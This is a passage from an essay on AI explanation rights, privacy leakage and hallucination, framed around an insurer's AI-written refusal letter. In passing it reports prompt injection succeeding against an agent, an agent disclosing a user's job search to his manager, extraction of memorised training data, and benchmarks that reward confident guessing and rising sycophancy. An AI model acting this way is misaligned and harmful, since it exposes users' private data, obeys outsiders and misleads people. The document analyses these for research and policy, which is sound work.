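In the EU, the GDPR already entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in February 2025, in a case involving the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused someone a contract costing about ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment, and Dun & Bradstreet resisted explaining how it had reached that assessment.

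The court held that the person must receive an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complicated formula would not be enough. Telling the person how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, and this is close to a counterfactual explanation. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

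Babic and colleagues propose justifying decisions with good reasons that may not have produced them. Under the ruling's words "actually applied", an insurer could offer such reasons in addition to an account of what the system did, but not in place of one. The ruling deals with secrecy more successfully than with the opacity of neural networks, because a court can order a company to disclose only what somebody can find out.

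Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, adds a separate right to an explanation. It applies to decisions that an organisation bases on certain high-risk AI systems and that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. If that person believes the decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, this right can cover decisions in which a human took a substantial part.

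The patient might not qualify even if she lived in Europe, because the Act's list of high-risk uses does not clearly include a private insurer's decision on a claim. The list does include risk assessment and pricing for health insurance, and public authorities' decisions about health care. The Act set Article 86 to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the rules on which systems count as high-risk, until December 2027 at the latest for the uses on this list, but it did not propose delaying Article 86. Under that proposal, people would have a right that depends on a classification not yet in force.

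American patients are often entitled to reasons when they are denied coverage, whether or not AI was involved. Federal rules require most private employers' health plans to give the specific reasons for a denial and the plan terms it is based on. An insurer cannot meet that duty by saying that its software is hard to understand.

### The refused patient, with an explanation

Suppose the insurer solves the opacity problem completely. Its letter now tells the patient which facts in her record led to the refusal, which policy term they fell under and what would have changed the result. Everything in the letter is true, and she understands it.

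If the record contains a mistake, she can probably find it. She now has something to argue against, so Vredenburgh's concern is largely met, as long as the insurer has an appeal process in which someone can reverse the decision. Without that process, she would have no way to change the decision even though she understood it.

Her ability to plan improves less, because she can decide what to do next but chose her policy before she knew how the insurer would apply it. To address Vaassen's concern, the insurer would have to explain its rules before people bought its policies, and then follow those rules.

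She may also find that the insurer made no mistake. Perhaps the letter says that the treatment would probably give her four more months and costs more than the insurer pays for four months. This explanation makes the ethical disagreement easier to see but does not settle who should decide what four months are worth. Lazar's concern about power and Susienka's complaint that no person made the decision both remain.

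The insurer could also have given the patient a good explanation without solving the technical problem. If one of its doctors had read the record, made the decision and written down the reasons, the patient could have contested them, even though the network that found the relevant pages was still opaque. But that would have taken the doctor's time, and the insurer bought the system to avoid that expense.

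## Privacy leakage: what can be protected, and what protection leaves out

The refusal letter also contained another patient's test results. The model may have reproduced them from its training text, or the system may have opened the wrong file while writing the letter. The insurer has to find out which happened, because fixing one problem would not fix the other.

### How a model comes to store a phone number

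Memorisation occurs when a model stores particular training examples in a form it can reproduce. Developers seldom want this. It happens because models are trained to predict each next piece of text, and a model can predict the last digits of a stranger's phone number only if it has stored them.

In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) measured what makes language models more likely to reproduce their training text. They gave a family of open models the beginnings of passages from that text and checked whether the models continued them word for word for 50 tokens, the word fragments that models process. A tenfold increase in model size raised the share of passages reproduced by 19 percentage points. The models were also more likely to reproduce a passage if it occurred more often in the training text or if they were given a longer beginning.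 The largest model completed 33% of passages when given 50 tokens and 65% when given 450.

Most of this was memory, since a similar-sized model trained on different text could complete only about 6% of the passages, against 40% for the one that had seen them. But the sample was deliberately chosen to include far more repeated text than the training data as a whole, so these percentages help identify what raises the risk but don't measure how much a model stores. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates that models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences.

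### What researchers have recovered

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues checked 1,800 passages that they suspected GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had copied from its training data. They found 604 pieces of memorised text. Much of it was harmless, such as news headlines and software licences, but 46 pieces from non-news text named people, and 32 contained contact details, half of them for private individuals.

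Later studies looked for personal details directly. According to *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026), 5,000 replies from one open model contained an average of 374 different email addresses from its training data. In *Leak It*, Maricato (2026) tested models on 500 training documents that each contained a real email address or phone number. A model with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, reproduced the exact address or number from 83 documents (16.6%). A model about one-seventeenth the size did so for 5.6%. Maricato excluded any detail that the model also produced after text from an unrelated document, since the model might produce that detail whatever text it was given.

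This check does not rule out guesses. If the text before an address names an employee and her company, a model can often work out the address from the pattern companies follow. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, tested three multilingual models in 32 languages and found that they recovered almost nothing when the prompt contained few such hints. The models recovered many phone numbers only when the prompt already contained most of the digits, for example in a fax number.

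Short passages cause a similar problem. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) compared passages from a model's training data with similar passages that could not have been in it. When asked for only ten tokens, the model reproduced the passages from outside its training data about 24% as often as those from inside it, so roughly a quarter of its apparent memorization was ordinary prediction.

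Some of Maricato's 83 documents may likewise contain addresses that the model guessed. The two studies also used different models and training text, so neither refutes the other. A correct guess still reveals the person's address, and deleting the address from the training data would not have prevented this.

People who are not trying to extract training text from a model rarely see much of it. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, gave three open models ordinary sentences as prompts. At most 0.03% of the replies copied at least 50 tokens of training text, compared with 0.14% to 0.52% when the prompts came from training documents. With no prompt, the models often copied as much as they did with training prompts, but most of the copied text was licences, code and templates.

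Commercial models can also reproduce their training text. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports recovering thousands of words of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, nearly word for word, from each of four such models, and 97.5% of one book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But copies and quotations of a famous book are all over the internet, so this is weak evidence about a blood test that appears in the training data once. If the other patient's results appeared only once, they would be very unlikely to surface in a stranger's letter, and a wrong file is the better explanation.

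### When the system holds the file

An AI agent needs private information to answer someone's email or process a claim. Cleaning its training data cannot stop it from passing that information to the wrong person.

Zhang, Guo and Li (2024), in *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI*, describe an agent that read an employee's calendar to answer an email from his manager. Although nobody had attacked the system, the agent told the manager that the employee was talking to other companies about a new job.

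Zhang and colleagues then tested whether users would catch such leaks. Before mentioning privacy, they had 300 people write a message and compare it with an agent's draft, chosen because it contained sensitive details. Participants later rated how harmful each disclosure would be. By those ratings, harmful disclosure was 15.7% with the messages participants had written. It would rise to 38.4% if those who preferred the agent's draft sent it, and to 55.0% if those who liked both equally also sent it. Because the researchers selected drafts that leaked, the study doesn't measure how often agents leak. The results do suggest that asking users to approve each message is a weak safeguard.

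*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) lists other ways agents can leak private data. An agent may have access to more files than its task requires, or its memory may carry one person's health data into a session with someone else. An agent may also follow instructions that an outsider has planted in a web page or email. In one test the paper cites, planted instructions worked about a quarter of the time on an agent built on GPT-4, a model from 2023.

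The insurer can use ordinary engineering to prevent the leak in the letter. If the system can open only the record of the patient whose claim it is processing, and starts each claim with an empty memory, it has no other patient's file to copy from. The other patient's results could still end up in the letter if a clerk had filed them under the wrong name, but a person writing the letter would have the same problem.

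### Cleaning, forgetting and filtering

Since repetition makes memorisation more likely, developers often remove duplicate documents before training. Maricato found no clear evidence that this protects personal details. A model trained on text without duplicates leaked them from 14.0% of the documents, and the standard version from 12.8%, a difference that could easily be chance. The test was too small to detect a modest improvement. The model without duplicates had also gone through its smaller dataset about one and a half times, which restored some of the repetition.

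Developers can also delete personal details from training text. Software easily spots a phone number by its format, but recognising that "the only dentist in the village" identifies someone is much harder. Deleting every such phrase would also remove much of what makes the text useful for training.

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as though it had never seen certain data. Retraining the model without the data is the surest method, but it is far too expensive to do for every request. Cheaper methods alter the parameters that seem to hold the information. *Private Memorization Editing* (2025) describes one such method for email addresses, phone numbers and web addresses. Its tests include one attacker who has some of the training text and another who knows little more than a person's name.

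Tests like these can show that unlearning has failed, but they cannot prove that it has worked. Cooper and colleagues point out that a model may still hold a passage their test does not detect. Unlearning also requires someone to know what to remove, and most people do not know what a model has stored about them.

A company can instead control the model's inputs and outputs. Carlini and colleagues suggested limiting the length of prompts, which would be of little use to an insurer with forty-page medical records. Maricato favours checking outputs against a list of known sensitive details, because an exact copy is easy to match. That works for a phone number, but a filter that searches for the wording of a test report would miss a paraphrase of the diagnosis.

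### A limit on what one person's data can change

All these methods depend on finding the sensitive details first. Differential privacy avoids that by limiting how much any one person's data can affect the result, whatever the data contain. Its definition is:

Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) in S] + δ

M is a randomized procedure, such as training a model. D and D′ are two datasets that differ only in one person's data, so D might include a patient's record and D′ leave it out. S is any set of possible results, such as all the models that would state her diagnosis, and Pr means probability. ε (epsilon) sets how far the two probabilities can differ, and *e* is about 2.718. δ (delta) is a small extra allowance, which developers keep close to zero. The limit must hold for every set of results and every such pair of datasets, in either order.

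Suppose ε is 2, δ is small enough to ignore, and training without the patient's record has a 1% chance of producing a model that outputs her diagnosis, perhaps by coincidence. Since e² is about 7.39, including her record can raise that chance to at most about 7.4%. The table gives the highest possible chance for other values of ε, using the limit in both directions.

| ε | If the chance without her record is 1% | If the chance without her record is 50% |
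|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 54.8% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 81.6% |
| 2 | 7.4% | 93.2% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.98% |

At ε = 8 the definition rules out almost nothing. A model trained with that value may still be quite safe in practice, because the definition describes the worst case and real attacks usually achieve much less. But the evidence for that safety comes from testing, as it does with the other defences.

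A low ε provides a guarantee that holds whatever an attacker already knows, as *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) notes. According to *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), further processing of the results cannot weaken this guarantee, provided it does not use the original data again.

### Training a model this way

In ordinary training, a computer calculates how each example should change the model's parameters, a change called a gradient. In private training, the computer first clips each gradient, shrinking it if it exceeds a maximum size, so that no unusual example has an outsized effect. It then combines the gradients from a large batch of examples and adds random noise. The model still learns a rule of grammar that thousands of examples share, but the noise hides one patient's diagnosis.

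*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a 1-billion-parameter model that Google researchers trained with this method. It was then the largest openly available language model trained privately from the start, with an ε of at most 2 and a δ of about one in nine billion. The researchers detected no memorisation when they tested it on roughly a million samples of its training text, but they did detect some in every version of Google's Gemma models trained without differential privacy.

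VaultGemma's guarantee covers a sequence of 1,024 tokens (several hundred words) rather than a person. If a patient's details appear in two sequences, the factor of 7.39 applies twice, so a 1% chance could become 55%. The researchers count repeated sequences separately, and their training mixture could include the same document up to seven times. Someone whose illness came up in dozens of forum threads would have almost no guarantee. Carlini and colleagues had already warned that differential privacy does not stop models from memorising heavily duplicated data.

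The protection also made the model worse. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, VaultGemma scored 11.24, compared with 39.75 for a Gemma 3 model of the same size and 6.00 for GPT-2. Google's researchers said VaultGemma performed roughly as well as ordinary models from five years earlier.

In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemma 3 and VaultGemma write encyclopedia articles on scientific topics, then used software to check the claims. On average, 50.4% of Gemma 3's claims and 39.5% of VaultGemma's passed the check. When VaultGemma had failed to learn a fact, it often wrote something false instead of leaving the fact out.

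In another experiment, Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries. When ε was 13 or lower, the model learned none of them, even those repeated 900 times in training. The noise that hides a rare patient's data also hides rare facts, so an insurer that switched to a privately trained model to stop leaks might find more invented guidelines in its letters.

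### Nobody can calculate the right ε

The definition of differential privacy specifies what a given ε guarantees, but not which ε to choose. When Ramesh and colleagues trained a model further on articles about AI, the software accepted 37.7% of the model's claims without differential privacy, 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. No formula can determine whether the stronger guarantee of a lower ε is worth the additional errors. A patient whose record is in the training data has reason to want a low ε, but anyone who needs an answer about a rare disease, possibly including that same patient, has reason to want a higher one.

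Developers also choose the unit of protection and the attacker to guard against. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* points out that private training protects people even from someone who has the model's parameters. A company that lets outsiders see only the model's replies may be giving up quality to guard against access that outsiders don't have.

These are ethical choices within a technical fix, like the insurer's choice of cut-off for refusing claims. They are harder for the public to debate because hardly anyone could say how moving from ε = 2 to ε = 8 would affect them.

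### The smoker who was not in the study

Even if no system ever revealed anything from a record it was trained on or given, conclusions drawn from data could still harm people. Cynthia Dwork, one of the computer scientists who devised differential privacy, gives the example of a smoker whose insurer raises his premium after learning from a medical study that smoking causes cancer. The study harmed him, but its conclusion would have been the same without his data, so on Dwork's account it did not leak his information.

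This is a sensible limit for a mathematical definition. Medical research consists largely of learning about some people from others, and the smoker may benefit if the study persuades him to quit. But lowering ε would not remove his complaint unless ε reached zero, and then nobody could learn anything from the data.

People also reveal information in ordinary writing. A mother who complains online that the pharmacy has run out of her son's insulin reveals that he probably has diabetes. A careful reader could always make such inferences, but few people had time to make them about thousands of strangers.

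Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested how far this has changed. They took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their professional profiles, and removed the direct identifiers. An AI agent with web access correctly identified 226 of them and misidentified 25, at a cost of one to four dollars per profile. These people had not been hiding, so they were probably easier to find than most.

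The researchers also gave the agent transcripts of interviews with 33 scientists, with the names removed. They judged that it identified nine of the scientists, though they could not fully verify this. That is fewer, but these scientists had reason to expect anonymity. Differential privacy in the agent's training would not have protected them, because the clues were in what they had said.

### Predictive privacy

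Mühlhoff (2025) argues in *The Ethics of AI* that predicting sensitive information about someone can violate their "predictive privacy", even if they never disclosed that information and were not in the training data. Mühlhoff, who wants AI ethics to start from power, thinks privacy law misses most of these violations because it protects the people whose data go into the model.

In his example, psychiatrists build a model that predicts depression from recordings of people's voices. Patients volunteer their recordings because they hope to improve treatment. If the finished model contains no personal data, the psychiatrists can legally sell it to a company that analyses job interviews. The company then uses it on applicants, who can refuse only by giving up their chance at the job. Some of the rejected applicants will have the same illness as the volunteers.

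Mühlhoff names differential privacy among the techniques that can make such a model anonymous. On his reading, the GDPR does not apply when companies copy and sell an anonymous model. So a successful privacy fix could make the model easier to pass on to employers.

A critic could fairly call the rejected applicant's treatment discrimination rather than a privacy violation, especially if she has never been depressed, since the model then reveals nothing true about her. But discrimination law usually helps people who can show that an employer treated them badly, and an applicant may never learn that a model assessed her voice. Mühlhoff treats predictive privacy as a common good because doing so would justify controlling the model before anyone uses it on her.

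Mühlhoff's argument is less convincing when he objects to applying statistics to individuals at all. He imagines Tina, a smoker whom others treat differently because smokers as a group have a higher risk of cancer. He calls this an abuse of knowledge about populations. But Tina's doctor would use the same statistics to offer her a scan, and few people would think the doctor had wronged her. Whether a prediction wrongs her seems to depend on who makes it and what they do with it.

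### The right information in the wrong place

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains the difference between Tina's doctor and her insurer. It holds that information can be shared without violating privacy if the sharing follows the norms of the setting the information comes from. Those norms depend on who the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared.

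A patient expects her doctor to send her test results to her insurer to support a claim. If the insurer then passes them to her employer, it breaks the norms under which she shared them, even if the transfer is secure and covered by a proper contract. The man whose agent told his manager about his job search has the same complaint, even though he gave the agent access to his calendar.

The theory is harder to apply where people disagree about the norms. Zhang and colleagues found that participants varied in how harmful they considered the same disclosure, and that their ratings did not always match the general norms that researchers use to test agents. New practices, such as using software to check applicants' speech for signs of depression during job interviews, may have no settled norms. Nissenbaum would ask whether the practice serves the purposes of the setting, but employers and applicants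 may well disagree about what an interview is for.

### Purpose limits and consent

Defenders of existing privacy law can accept all these examples and say that the law already has suitable tools. The GDPR generally requires organisations to collect personal data for stated purposes and not to reuse them in incompatible ways, and it often requires consent. Engineers can help enforce such rules by restricting who can open a file and recording why each person opened it. On this view, nothing important remains unprotected once technology stops the leaks, because the law governs how the data are used.

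Consent is the weaker of the two tools. The smoker cannot protect himself by refusing to join the study, because other smokers' data are enough to draw conclusions about him. An applicant who must agree to a voice analysis or lose the job has little choice.

Purpose limits are more promising. Mühlhoff and the legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier would extend them from data to models. Developers would have to state a model's purpose before training it, and could not reuse or sell it for an incompatible purpose, even if the model was anonymous. The psychiatrists could then promise their volunteers that no employer would get the model. But the rule might also stop a suicide helpline from adapting the model to recognise callers in danger, unless a regulator accepted that purpose as compatible. And an insurer could still state its purpose as "managing risk", which would cover nearly anything.

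Lawmakers can also regulate how information is used, whatever its source. American insurers that sell individual health policies generally cannot charge people more because of a medical condition, even if they learn of it lawfully or predict it correctly. Most states do let them charge smokers up to 50% more, so Dwork's smoker could face a higher premium. Lawmakers protected patients with diabetes by deciding what insurance should be for, and privacy technology could not have replaced that decision.

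Such rules work best against organisations that have to show their conduct to someone. A regulator can check an insurer's prices, but it has no comparable way to notice that a stranger has spent four dollars finding out who wrote a pseudonymous post.

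## Hallucination: how far it can be reduced, and what accuracy leaves out

The invented guideline should be the easiest of the insurer's three faults to fix, because anyone can look up whether a guideline exists. But language models have cited nonexistent sources since they first became popular, in large part because of how developers train and test them.

### Why models make things up

Kalai and colleagues show that a base model, a language model trained only to predict text, should be expected to produce false statements even if everything in its training text is true.

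They compare writing statements with an easier task, which is sorting them into valid statements and errors. Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid and half are plausible errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test, because it gives every piece of text a probability. The tester counts a statement as "valid" if its probability is above a cut-off, which is one divided by the number of possible errors. The two tasks are then related like this:

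e ≥ 2m − v − δ

Here *e* is the share of the model's own output that is wrong, and *m* is the share of test statements that the model sorts wrongly. The other two terms are usually small. *v* is the number of possible valid statements divided by the number of possible errors. For a birthday, for example, there are far more wrong dates than right ones. δ is the gap between how often the model produces statements above the cut-off and how often such statements occur in the training text, which ordinary training narrows. A base model that sorts 10% of the statements wrongly should therefore get almost 20% of its own statements wrong, or more. Any probability that it fails to give to true statements goes to alternatives, most of which are false.

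Models do well where facts follow a pattern, as spelling mostly does, but birthdays follow no pattern. When Kalai and colleagues asked one open model three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to respond only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

They prove a second limit for facts like these. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The proof builds on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. When many facts in a sample appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all, and a model can only guess at those.

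A model is unlikely to reproduce another patient's blood test because the test appears rarely in its training text. Guidelines for rare diseases also appear rarely there, so a model is unreliable about them.

### Tests that reward guessing

Further training could teach a model to say "I don't know", which researchers call abstaining. But developers want their models to do well on the tests people use to compare them, and most of those tests give no credit for abstaining. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit and one gave partial credit.

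They propose telling the model how sure it should be before it answers. If the threshold is *t*, a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. When the model's answer has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*.

If *t* is 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 60% confident would score 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points on average by guessing, so it should abstain. If the test only marks answers right or wrong, the same guess is worth 0.6 points on average, so the model should make it.

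| Chance of being right | Right-or-wrong marking | t = 0.5 (penalty 1) | t = 0.75 (penalty 3) | t = 0.9 (penalty 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Every figure in the right-or-wrong column is positive, and the figure would still be positive for a model that was only 1% sure of its answer. A developer who trains a model to maximize that score is training it to present guesses as confident answers.

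Testers have begun to change this. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, bases its main ranking on nine tests, one of which deducts points for wrong answers (*Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*). Kalai and colleagues think one such test among many will not outweigh the rest, so they would add penalties to established tests of other skills, such as fixing software.

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

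Some researchers believe that no amount of retraining or retesting will eliminate hallucination. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) offers several proofs that it is inevitable.

One proof lists every possible model and every possible question. It defines the true answer to the first question as something other than the first model's answer, the true answer to the second as something other than the second model's, and so on, so that every model on the list is wrong about something. But these "true" answers are chosen only to contradict the models. The proof shows that no model could be right under every imaginable set of facts, not that a model must be wrong about which clinical guidelines exist.

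Another proof uses the halting problem, the task of determining whether a given computer program will eventually stop. Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this for all programs. Mohsin and colleagues conclude that a model must give wrong answers to infinitely many such questions. Their proof allows the model only two replies, "stops" and "does not stop", so the model cannot say that it doesn't know.

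They also argue that a model of limited size cannot store an unlimited number of unrelated facts. That is true, but a model could still decline to answer when it lacks a fact, just as a librarian can admit that the library does not have a book.

Kalai and colleagues reply that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. A system that combined a calculator with a list of questions and known answers, and responded "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate, though most people would find it of little use. They also cite theoretical work suggesting that, for many kinds of language, a model that goes beyond its training text must either produce some invalid statements or fail to produce some valid ones.

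The impossibility proofs therefore show that no model can answer everything correctly, but they don't rule out a model that sometimes abstains. Whether engineers can fix hallucination in practice depends on how well they can get a model to abstain when it should, and on how many good answers they lose by doing so.

### Looking things up

The most obvious remedy is retrieval, in which the system searches for documents and bases its answer on them. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested retrieval with difficult questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Models had to cite a source for each factual claim and then answer two follow-up questions. A second AI system opened the sources, including long PDFs, and checked whether they supported the claims.

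On the medical guidelines, 85.6% of Claude Opus 4.5's claims failed this check without web search, and 29.2% failed with it. But web search did not help GPT-5.2 on the legal questions, where its failure rate rose from 33.5% to 35.6%.

For the research questions, Fan and colleagues counted false references separately from content that the source did not support. Web search cut the share of Claude's claims with a false reference from 38.6% to 7.0%, and the share with unsupported content from 83.9% to 29.5%. GPT-5.2's false references fell to a similar 6.4%, but 51.6% of its claims still had unsupported content.

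The insurer could stop its letters from citing invented guidelines by checking every title against a list of real ones. These results suggest that a letter might then cite a real guideline for a claim that isn't in the guideline. The patient's doctor would find that error harder to spot, since she would have to read the guideline instead of just searching for it.

Mistakes can also persist through a conversation. Between 3% and 20% of the false references in the models' first answers reappeared in later ones, apparently because the models treated their own earlier text as evidence.

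### Getting a model to abstain

Developers can reward a model for abstaining during training, as Yamin and colleagues did when they taught small models to withhold a decision if information about the consequences of a mistake was missing. It is harder to teach a model to recognise the limits of what it has learned. Fan and colleagues asked models short questions about artworks and research papers, some real but obscure and others invented. The models often declined to answer questions about the invented works but guessed about the obscure ones. The researchers suspect that a real but little-known paper leaves just enough trace in the training text to make a guess worthwhile.

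A simpler method is to ask the model how sure it is. Şenol (2026), in *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, had eleven models list the information they needed for each of 817 multiple-choice questions and rate their confidence in each item. The system answered only if the average rating was at least 0.9. For every 1,000 questions, wrong answers fell from 131 to 89, but right answers fell from 869 to about 786. The method lost roughly two right answers for each wrong one it avoided, so it is worth using only where a wrong answer does at least twice as much harm as a right answer does good.

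Other methods look for signs of uncertainty without relying on the model's own rating. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, asked three older OpenAI models each question several times, then reworded it, and measured how well the answers agreed with one another and with the documents supplied. The system blocked answers with a poor combined score. It worked badly when two documents contradicted each other, because two of the models picked one document and repeated its answer consistently. The system let through 70% of those cases.

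When told to abstain if the evidence was insufficient, the models caught most of the contradictions, but two of them each declined one of the ten questions they should have answered. With both safeguards, the hallucination rate was between 0% and 4%. These numbers are rough, since the main test had only 50 questions and the figure for wrongly declined questions is based on only ten.

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten fairly small models and calculated, before each one wrote anything, whether its internal activity favoured answering or abstaining. This activity favoured answering less strongly when a question had no answer, so it carried some information about whether the model could answer. It still favoured answering for 27% of the unanswerable questions.

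Nguyen and colleagues traced this to a small group of components, typically about 5% of the total. Some pushed the model towards answering early in the computation, and others later pushed it towards abstaining, often too weakly. Making the later ones up to 1,000 times stronger hardly reduced the number of unsupported answers. But a small added program that read the activity of the whole group chose correctly between answering and abstaining 12.2 percentage points more often than the models did. It also cut unnecessary abstentions by a factor of 2.5. Developers could build this program into their models, but an insurer that rents its model usually could not.

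### What the published rates measure

At the end of 2026, published hallucination rates ranged from 4% to well over 50%. Much of the difference comes from testers using different denominators.

The test in Artificial Analysis' ranking requires models to recall specific facts without looking anything up. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, built the original version from 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields including health and law. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, which also include those it declined to answer or answered only partially. When Gemini 3 Flash scored 91%, TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* had to explain that this did not mean 91% of all its answers were false.

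Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports a hallucination rate of 4% for Gemini 4 Carbon, the lowest of any model. On the earlier set of questions, the lowest rate Artificial Analysis listed was at one point 17%. A model with only 1.7 billion parameters now has a rate of 8%. Since a model that small cannot store many facts, it presumably keeps its rate low by often declining to answer.

Claude Fable 5.2 has the best net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. At its highest setting, it answers 79% of the questions correctly and has a net score of 67, so it must answer about 12% wrongly. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the 21% of questions it doesn't get right, is therefore about 57%.

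| Test and model | Rate | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience v1.1, Gemini 4 Carbon | 4% | Questions it did not answer correctly |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1, Claude Fable 5.2 | about 57% | Questions it did not answer correctly |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1, Claude Fable 5.2 | about 12% | All questions |
| HalluHard, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | 30.2% | Checkable claims, or whole replies for programming |
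| HalluHard, Claude Opus 4.5 without web search | 60.0% | Checkable claims, or whole replies for programming |

The HalluHard figures count a claim as a hallucination if the cited source does not support it, even if the claim is true. HalluHard's questions are deliberately hard, and AA-Omniscience's are also difficult, so these rates don't predict how often a model will be wrong about an ordinary insurance claim. Opus 4.5 is several generations behind Anthropic's current models. Fan and colleagues found that newer and larger models in the same family usually did better, so the current models' rate is probably lower.

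Scores on the knowledge test have risen quickly. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched it in November 2025, even the best models gave only slightly more right answers than wrong ones. A year later the best net score was 67, even though the company had since removed the questions that had become too easy.

### Old failures, retested

Many arguments about AI's unreliability cite studies of models that hardly anyone still uses. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) retested 50 widely cited findings about language models, most of them weaknesses, on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They fitted a trend for each finding and estimated how much of the original effect was left by the end of September 2026.

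A finding counted as expired if a fifth or less of its effect remained. Of the findings, 44% had expired, 34% had weakened, 16% had persisted and 6% had grown stronger. An expired effect can still be strong in a particular model.

One of the findings that no longer held concerned invented references. In 2023, William Walters and Esther Wilder found that 55% of the works cited in short literature reviews by ChatGPT did not exist. Queen and Zou gave the same prompts to GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which rarely invented a citation, though some other models still did. Models also still hallucinated on specialist subjects and invented names of software packages, but less than before.

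Three findings had grown stronger. Models favoured their own output more when judging models' work, were more inclined to praise whatever a user preferred, and produced "random" numbers that were less random. Better factual accuracy evidently does not improve every other kind of reliability.

Courts still have to deal with material invented by AI. In 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a filing that cited decisions ChatGPT had made up. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin has since kept a public database of cases in which courts dealt with such material, and it had more than 500 entries by late 2025. This count can keep rising while models' error rates fall, because more people use them for legal work, and it includes only the inventions that somebody noticed. But it shows that a fault can become rare in the best models and still do damage through older models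 and careless users.

### Indifference to truth

In 2024 the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued that "hallucination" is the wrong word, because it suggests that a model normally perceives the world and sometimes misperceives it. They preferred "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. For Frankfurt, a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true, unlike a liar, who pays attention to the truth in order to hide it. Hicks and colleagues think ChatGPT's output is bullshit at least in this sense, because it is designed to produce text that resembles human writing. This applies to its true statements as much as its false ones, since it produces both in the same way.

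If they are right, a perfectly accurate model would still be a bullshitter, and the insurer's letter would be objectionable even if every word were true.

Sarah Fisher, another philosopher, argued the same year that language models can bullshit but don't have to. On her account, a model bullshits when it answers a factual question without first assessing whether the answer is true, and suitable safeguards can prevent this. If the insurer's system looks up each guideline and deletes any citation it can't find, the letter's citations depend on which guidelines exist, as a careful clerk's would.

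Nguyen and colleagues' experiments complicate the charge further, because a model whose internal activity differs between answerable and unanswerable questions is not completely insensitive to what it can support. When it answers an unanswerable question anyway, it looks a little like someone who tells a story despite having reason to doubt it. But the comparison may be misleading, because Frankfurt was describing an attitude, and it is unclear that a model has attitudes. Something without attitudes, such as a broken thermometer, can give false readings without being indifferent to the temperature.

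The charge fits the insurer better. A company that sends out thousands of letters without checking whether they are true is indifferent to truth in Frankfurt's sense, even if the letters happen to be right. Fixing the model would make the letters reliable without making the company care whether they are true, and that indifference would matter again if the model got worse. Who should be liable for the false letters is a separate question.

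A letter can also mislead without containing anything false. The insurer's system might cite a real guideline that supports the refusal and quote it correctly, but leave out a newer one that recommends the treatment. Every claim would pass Fan and colleagues' check, but the patient would still form a false belief about the evidence and might give up an appeal she could have won. A human claims officer can do this too, but a more accurate model might do it more convincingly. To prevent it, the insurer would have to ask its system for the best evidence against each refusal as well as the evidence for it, and tell the patient what it found.

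### Who sets the threshold

Kalai and colleagues write that the ideal penalty for a wrong answer might reflect the real harm it would do. They call this impractical because the harm depends on the question, the use and the people affected. For tests, they accept thresholds that are somewhat arbitrary or even random, as long as the instructions state them. But a company that uses a model on patients, or a developer who builds a model into a product, needs a threshold they can defend.

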